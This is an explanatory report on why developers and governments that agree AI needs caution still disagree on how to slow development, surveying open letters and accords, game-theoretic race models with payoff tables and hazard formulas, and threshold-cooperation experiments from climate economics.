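# Why agreement that AI needs caution rarely becomes agreement on how developers should slow down

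## What developers and governments agree on, and what an agreement would have to specify

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which its models improve. Within days, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed him. On 29 September, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. Its four measures, listed in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), concern internal controls and audits and do not limit how fast models improve.

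For almost a decade, company leaders and researchers have said that advanced AI needs care, but they have rarely agreed on who should slow down, by how much, what should trigger the slowdown and who should inspect it. Competition and politics explain much of this, but it is also partly because people often mean quite different things by the same words.

### The parties and their vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also train large models, and several Chinese companies follow some months behind. Most of this work happens in the United States and China, so those two governments matter more than any others. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures the length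 of tasks that AI models can complete by themselves, test models and report what they find.

Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not necessarily stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei rules out a halt to training. He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (make the models' aims and behaviour match what the developers intend) and wants outsiders to confirm that they have done so. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Business Standard explained that a company might delay a large training run, hold back a release or wait for another round of outside tests.

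A pause temporarily halts the training or development of more capable models, while pacing only slows it. Compliance with a pause is much easier to check, because a company either trains a more capable model or it does not. To check pacing directly, inspectors would have to compare a company's speed with the speed it would otherwise have reached, which nobody can observe. A pacing rule therefore needs an observable substitute, such as a minimum wait between models or a cap on computing power.

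A trigger is an observable condition that, once met, obliges a developer to slow, stop or add safeguards. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed parts of the development of a model called Astra after early evidence suggested that it could reach a level of hacking skill that the company's own rules define as "critical". Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

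Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round of development. People apply the term to very different degrees of automation. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, while people still chose which problems to work on. It reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and said that no such system existed yet. Three months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are compatible, but a rule would have to specify which meaning it used, because a ban under the looser definition would outlaw everyday work at every frontier developer, while a ban under the stricter one would currently outlaw nothing.

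### Four statements, 2017 to 2025

The best-known early attempt at common ground came out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. Two of the 23 norms in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern the pace of development. One is that developers "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and the other is that systems designed to improve themselves rapidly need "strict safety and control measures". The signatories already understood why developers would be tempted to cut corners. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) pointed to the money, prestige and market power that go to whoever makes a breakthrough first. But the principles include no standard for judging what counts as cutting corners, and they don't specify who should control self-improving systems.

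In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made a more specific proposal. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how the pause would be verified.

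Critics also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The organisers replied in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but they gave no figure. They also accepted that writing the shared safety rules would take longer than six months, which left open what developers should do when the pause ended. Amodei objects in retrospect that a pause would have achieved little, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.

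Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence in which the signatories call reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts took the danger seriously. They attached no policy, so signing committed no one to any action. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people in the field had signed. Among them were the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Meta's leaders had not signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

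The statement of October 2025 had the broadest backing of the four. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". But the signatories did not say who would judge whether the consensus existed, or at what point on the way to superintelligence a developer would have to stop.

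The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that nobody had explained how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details afterwards. That may well be how movements start, but the details were still missing by autumn 2026.

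### Five questions

Any working agreement has to settle five things: whom it binds, what it limits, what starts and ends the limit, how the parties check compliance, and what happens if someone breaks it. Anthropic's June essay covers three of these. The company wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and that it needs several leading developers in several countries, each able to verify that the others have stopped.

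An agreement would have to specify whom it covers, because a slowdown that leaves out a capable rival lets that rival take the lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, have estimated how quickly rivals would catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, some other developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose an agreement that would bind every country.

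A common rule is a limit that binds every frontier developer at once. Without one, a developer can still make a unilateral commitment, which holds whatever its rivals do, such as Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. It can also make a conditional commitment, which holds only if its rivals do the same. For example, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, which requires nothing of Anthropic until they do.

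The simplest candidate for a limit is the computation used in training, which engineers count in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. This limit is severe, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public when they wrote, took about four times the upper figure. It would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation every year. They would therefore restrict some research on algorithms too, but research is far harder to define and inspect than a stock of chips. Amodei would rather set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would more directly address the danger he fears but has the problem with definitions described above.

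A limit could start on a set date, after a certain test result or after an accident. Scher and colleagues instead propose a halt that would begin when states sign and last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. An agreement should define the end of a limit as carefully as its start, because a company that cannot tell when a limit will lift has good reason to refuse it.

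Anthropic thinks compliance would be the hardest part to check, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many innocent uses. The company cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but adds that such regimes took decades to build. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They propose that the coalition locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia processors worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored sites. Amodei proposes giving embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators could see what counting chips would miss, such as how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own safety rules,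 but only if the company or its government lets them in.

The last question, what happens after a breach, has received the least attention. The White House accord carries no penalties. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions, but mainly to get reluctant states to join. Yet Anthropic itself calls the incentive to cheat quietly "enormous", since whoever continues while others stop could take the lead, and a modest fine would hardly outweigh that. The obvious sanction is for everyone else to resume work, which would remove the cheat's advantage but also restart the race.

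### How two parties can agree and still disagree

Suppose two developers both promise to "slow down if it becomes dangerous". One leads the field, and the other, in a different country, is six months behind.

| Question | The leader | The follower |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the promise bind? | Every company within a year of the frontier | The leader alone, until others match its models |
| What does it limit? | Computing power for new training runs | The use of AI to do AI research |
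| What starts and ends it? | Serious harm outside a laboratory; six months | A worrying test result; agreement among independent scientists |
| Who checks? | Evaluators whom each company chooses | International inspectors with access to every data centre |
| What follows a breach? | The other side may resume at once | Fines and loss of access to chips |

A sensible person could defend any of these answers on safety grounds, but most of them also benefit the company that gives them. The leader has better algorithms, so it loses less from a cap on computing power, while the follower gains if research automation stops before it has caught up. Neither can easily tell whether the other is motivated by safety or by competition.

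Similarly, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that the signatories' comments diverge sharply. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised the drafting because the organisers asked only for preparation, which let people sign without agreeing that the time to slow had come. But asking only for preparation also postpones the five questions.

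### Those outside the consensus

Some influential people see no need to slow down. On the day of the accord Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI, which he expects to outdo the industrial revolution, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Two of the accord's signatories, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, have played down the fear of runaway AI and prefer to leave safety to each company. Some academics are also sceptical, including Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who complained of a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, Scientific American reported. The sceptics have a point about some of the evidence, since Anthropic concedes that its most striking number, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

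Others object to who would carry out the slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, warned that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everyone. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes a harsher version of the charge from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

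Scher and colleagues think pacing is too weak, though they accept that a halt would give up real benefits and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he believes developers can build it safely. The two sides disagree most about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence and that finding out could take decades, in which case a developer that slowed for two years would still reach the dangerous point without a solution.

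## Formal models of why developers who fear the same catastrophe still race

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard if both men mean what they say. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has more than one answer, and the right one depends largely on how dangerous the developers believe the technology to be.

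### The same fear in two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or hold back. If only one races, it builds the system first, and if both race, each has an even chance of doing so. Whoever builds the system has a 10% chance of losing control of it, in which case both developers lose 900 points. If the system works, the winner gains a prize and the other developer loses the same amount. If both hold back, both score zero. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, uses this set-up, and the numbers here are only illustrations.

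In the first case, the prize is 200 points, and a developer that races alone can expect 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 900 = 90 points. Each cell below lists A's score first.

| Prize of 200 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −270, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, −270 | −90, −90 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by racing, and the same is true of B. So both race and score −90, although both would prefer zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't help, because each developer would still gain 90 points by breaking its promise while the other kept to it. An agreement would need a penalty of more than 90 points, and someone able to detect cheating and impose the penalty.

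Now cut the prize to 50 and leave the danger exactly as it was.

| Prize of 50 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −135, −45 |
| **A races** | −45, −135 | −90, −90 |

Two developers who both race still expect −90 each, but a lone racer now expects to lose 45 points, because the prize no longer makes up for the risk. A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Even without penalties, A should hold back as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. At even odds, A expects −67.5 whether it races or holds back.

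Unlike these tables, which vary the prize, the forum post varies the chance of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 10%. Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates of at least 10%, so the writer argues that, by their own estimates, cooperation should be possible. Hunter Ash, a critic whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, thinks the chance of doom would have to be well above 50%, because a side that holds back can't retaliate if its rival secretly builds a system that works. That is a good reason for A to race if it expects B to race, but it doesn't make racing attractive when B is holding back.

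The ratio of nine is harder to defend because nobody has measured it. One reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. For that leader, the prize could be large enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

Academic and policy analysts also disagree about which game describes the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for the United States to race also make the race self-defeating. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it risks war between great powers as well as loss of control, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the American policy institute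 RAND, use a different label in the title of their report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

### How competition erodes safety

These tables allow only two choices, but in practice a developer can also race a little less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, includes this option. In the model, several teams each have some level of capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

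In a model by Armstrong and his co-authors, how much safety a team gives up depends on how many rivals it has and how much it would mind losing to them. The second factor, called enmity, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which capability varies. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but with five teams it is still 60%.

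Their most surprising result is that the risk for two fully hostile teams rises from 50% to 67% if all teams learn one another's capabilities. A leader that discovers a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a leader that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to.

In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the number of competitors also affects safety. An industry has a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) has a negative expected value for them.

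### Gan's model: a private prize and a shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much a common rule would slow companies down. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. In the baseline race, half goes to capabilities and 5% to safety.

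The danger is expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from having a dangerous model in use, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A year of it at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Slowing down therefore raises risk in one way and lowers it in another, because companies spend more months exposed at each level of capability but know more about safety when they reach it.

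The overall probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. In the baseline race, H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

A company that delays by one more month postpones its profits, which costs it 0.25% of their value at Gan's discount rate. If that were the only cost, the delay would be worth it whenever it cut H by more than 0.0025. But the delay also protects the company's two rivals. Because the company isn't rewarded for protecting them, it counts only one third of the benefit, and the delay has to cut H by three times as much, or 0.0075, to be worth it to the company. Gan calls this gap the hazard externality.

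The company must also consider the commercial prize. Each month of head start improves its odds against each rival by about 8%, so a company one year ahead of two level competitors wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Because delay gives up some of this advantage, the cut in H that a month's delay must deliver rises by another 0.075. The full requirement is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r the discount rate, κ the value of a head start and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083.

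A common rule would slow all three companies equally, so it wouldn't change any company's odds of winning, and whoever set the rule would count the danger to all of them. Under such a rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts H by as little as 0.0025, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing company would need.

| Scenario, with 5% of computing power for safety | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
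|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% for almost six years is nearly a halt, so the large fall in risk comes from something closer to a pause than to the pacing Amodei has in mind. If the rule can delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 47%.

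Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also lowers the risk much less than a common rule on speed. In Gan's model, when every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, they put all the rest into capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. The White House accord covers audits and does not limit speed, so it could lower the risk somewhat but would not slow the race.

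One company's restraint achieves little either. If only one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, it removes most of its own third of the hazard. The chance of catastrophe would still be about 61% if its rivals changed nothing. But they slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk drops to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. A joint promise would not hold without enforcement, because each company would gain by speeding up again. The race is a prisoner's dilemma for these companies, even at a 75% risk of catastrophe.

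Open publication slows the race in this model, although people often assume that sharing research fuels it. If every company immediately publishes all its findings on capabilities, no company can get ahead, so moving faster no longer helps it win the prize. Each company's research also advances the whole industry, so a company that considers speeding up faces the full increase in hazard rather than a third of it. With both reasons to race gone, the companies slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

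Real companies would publish late and keep some work private, as Gan acknowledges. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, which could be a serious problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leading country and assumes that it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. In the model, if the leader halted, the follower would catch up in 12 months. Publishing everything would presumably shorten that time. A common rule confined to one country also allows foreign rivals to catch up, and some domestic rules can raise the worldwide risk by letting a reckless follower close the gap just as the technology becomes most dangerous.

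### Where Gan's numbers come from, and where they break down

The 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and the 40% risk that Gan uses to calibrate the value of safety research all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and none of these percentages is a forecast. The group judged that developers could reach the 40% figure under a regime of safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is below a stated level). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another of Gan's papers, notes that the group's example of a limit is 1% a month for each company. Gan assumes the size of the prize and sets the value of a head start at whatever makes racing companies spend half their computing power on capabilities. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to motivate companies for them to race this fast, but it can't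 show that they would.

The prize's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is also uncertain. It is 91% if Gan removes the prize before the hazard externality, and 39% in the reverse order. The average of the two orders falls to 44% when the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The calibration fails in two situations, because no value of a head start makes a research share of 50% an equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody gains by changing alone). One is a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. Packing the same total danger into less time makes each month at a dangerous level riskier, so companies have more reason to hurry through. Such a short takeoff is plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan cites for its length range from 9 to 18 months. If the value of a head start stays at its baseline, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the maximum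 the model allows.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At a risk that low, companies would spend more than half their computing power on capabilities even if they gained nothing from speed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, so many experts' estimates fall below the threshold. Gan replies that those surveys ask about AI in general, while the model assumes a takeoff at full speed, which ought to be more dangerous. That seems fair, but the results still matter most to people who already think the danger is high.

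A further assumption is that a month of safety research teaches as much with early AI models as with later ones. Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the risk, so racing companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

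### When rivals can see each other and respond

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so none can respond to a rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their development speed at any moment and observe each other's changes. Speeds range from 0, a pause, to 1, a race. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of public institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

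In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. The unit of time is left open, but if one unit is 20 months, their main example has α = 10% a month and β = 5% a month. Profits then grow by 10 − 5 = 5% a month if both firms race, and by 2.5% if both pace at half speed (g = ½). Racing therefore adds 2.5 points of growth a month but brings the hazard.

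With a constant hazard λ and a discount rate r, joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times current profit, and joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Comparing the two, pacing pays at least as well when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% a month. By Gan's formula, a hazard of that size means a 26% chance of catastrophe within a year. The example's hazard is higher, at 4.5% a month. With its discount rate of 15% a month, pacing is worth 8.0 months of current profit and racing is worth 6.9.

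That inequality compares joint pacing with joint racing, but each firm chooses its speed alone, so Fudenberg and Koh must also check whether a firm would gain by deviating. A firm that abandons pacing can always do at least as well as it would if both raced, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed. If the hazard is below 2.5% a month, joint racing is better for each firm than pacing, so racing is the only equilibrium.

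A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the growth from its own capability, α, and gets no relief from β. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 5% a month in the example, or about 45% a year. Above that level, racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

Between 2.5% and 5% a month, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do, as in the assurance game. In the example, a firm with a small lead earns 6.8 months' worth of profit if it slows until its rival catches up, and 6.9 if it keeps racing. That small difference is enough to keep both firms racing towards an outcome neither wants.

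Firms can also lose the chance to pace themselves. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the firms would have to pause and remain exposed to the hazard while safety caught up. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard, they would pause only if safety could catch up within about two and a half months, and would otherwise keep racing. More patient firms would wait longer. But if safety research is already a year behind, as many advocates of a slowdown fear, a voluntary slowdown is unlikely under this model.

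### Hidden models

All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other has built, but companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between the moment a firm develops a capability and the moment its rival sees it. A firm that cheats during the delay builds up a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing in response. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

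In the example, their formula implies that pacing can withstand a delay of up to about 12 months. With a longer delay, both firms would still rather pace together than race together, but each would cheat, so secrecy turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing can withstand any delay only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that one remedy is to have evaluators work inside the companies, which would shorten the delay. Amodei's proposal to let such evaluators in would also shorten it.

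In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, more information makes disaster more likely, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh. The results differ because of what developers can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters the rival from doing so. This suggests that inspectors should report whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace, but be more careful about revealing exactly how close its rivals are.

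### Rival states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, presents a similar model for governments, in which two states either race towards superintelligence or pause. The result depends on four quantities: the gap between the states' capabilities, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The paper expresses the harm as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, so a value of 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

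Their formulas give four outcomes. The figures below are for one of the cases they plot, in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low.

| Outcome | What the states do | Cost of losing control at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, for equal states |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9, for equal states |
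| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Above 8.9, for equal states |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | 1.0 to 3.7, if the leader would win nine times in ten when both make the same choice |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is an assurance game. Cooperation gets easier when winning matters less. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, Trust starts at a cost of about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has almost the same effect.

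The payoff tables above do not include Subversion because it needs unequal players. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, argued in September 2026 that Amodei's plan assumes this kind of inequality, with China unwilling to stop and the United States using chip controls to keep it from catching up. Sinha objects that Subversion ends when the follower comes to fear catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not achieve this. The formulas support his view of the follower's motives. When the gap is wider, the follower has less to lose by gambling, so it would have to consider catastrophe even worse before it agreed to pause. But a wider gap also makes the gamble less likely to succeed. A follower with a 10% chance of success when both sides make the same choice can raise it to about 33% by racing while the leader pauses, whereas one with a 1% chance can reach only about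 4%. Chip controls could therefore reduce the danger even if they made the follower no more willing to stop.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they chose based loosely on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses may still build superintelligence first, and if it does, it runs no risk. The model therefore assumes that a pause is certain to make the technology safe, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone yet knows how to do. The model also covers a single decision by two states that each act as one person. The preprint lists all of these assumptions as simplifications except the perfect safety of a pause.

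The preprint concludes that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, because open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023 suggest that people increasingly fear losing control. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence. The evidence of growing concern is real, but it doesn't show whether leaders also value winning more. Sinha quotes Trump as saying that "Whoever wins AI, wins". If leaders come to value winning more as their fear grows, the level of fear needed for a moratorium will rise too.

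### How large each developer believes the hazard to be

In most of these models, developers can restrain themselves without a government once they believe the hazard is large enough. That threshold varies widely, mainly because the models count the damage differently. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about their own lost profits, so in the example they must expect at least a 26% chance of disaster within a year before they would rather pace. In the forum post, disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a total chance of 10% is enough. A company whose leaders take other people's deaths into account will slow down at a much lower risk than one that answers only to its shareholders.

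Companies in Gan's model keep racing even at a 75% risk because they cannot respond to one another. A company that speeds up never provokes a reaction, so fear of a wider race cannot deter it. Enough fear could still produce restraint among companies that can respond. Actual companies can watch each other's releases and adjust, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but Gan's is closer to how little they see of each other's internal work. Unless companies get better ways to see inside their rivals, the case for a rule imposed from outside is stronger than Fudenberg and Koh's basic model suggests.

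All of these models also give both sides the same estimate of the danger, but actual developers disagree about it, and one optimist can be enough to turn an assurance game into a race. In the game with a prize of 50, suppose that A still puts the chance of disaster at 10% while B puts it at 2%. By B's estimate, it gains 31 points from racing alone and does better by racing whatever A does. A would have held back against a rival as worried as itself, but it can work out that B will race. Holding back would then give A −135 and racing would give it −90, so A races too.

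A developer may not know what its rival believes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that would each stop if the other did, where stopping is permanent and each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two reasonable firms almost always stop in time. At intermediate levels of trust, both stopping at once and racing to disaster are possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that can find out fairly quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

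## Experiments and simulation exercises on cooperating to avoid a shared disaster

Formal models predict what developers would do if they calculated correctly and cared only about their own results. Experiments can test such predictions on real people, usually with small sums of money at stake. The most useful experiments for this subject come from climate economics, where researchers studied whether people cooperate less when they can't tell exactly where a danger begins.

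### A known threshold and an uncertain one

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, so contributing all 20 cost €11. Every chip in the project paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. A separate €20 payment ensured that nobody went home in debt.

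Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal amount. Everyone could see these proposals and pledges, but neither was binding. The students then all contributed at the same time.

Ten groups played each of the four versions of the game. In the first, a group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss. In the second, the threshold was the same, but a spinning wheel set the loss at between €10 and €20. In the third, the wheel set the threshold at between 100 and 200 chips, and in the fourth it set both the threshold and the loss.

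When the threshold and the loss were both known, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, all ten did. But when only the threshold was uncertain, students pledged slightly more than when both were known (15.8 chips each instead of 14.7) and contributed about half as much (7.7 instead of 15.1). Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 gave so little that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

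The students' incentives explain most of this. The table shows what one student can expect to earn, excluding the €20, if the other nine each give their full share. That share is 15 chips when the threshold is 150 and 20 chips when the group needs 200 to be sure of safety.

| The student gives | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €2.75 | €17.00 |
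| The ten cheap chips | €2.25 | €18.00 |
| A full share | €12.50 | €10.00 |

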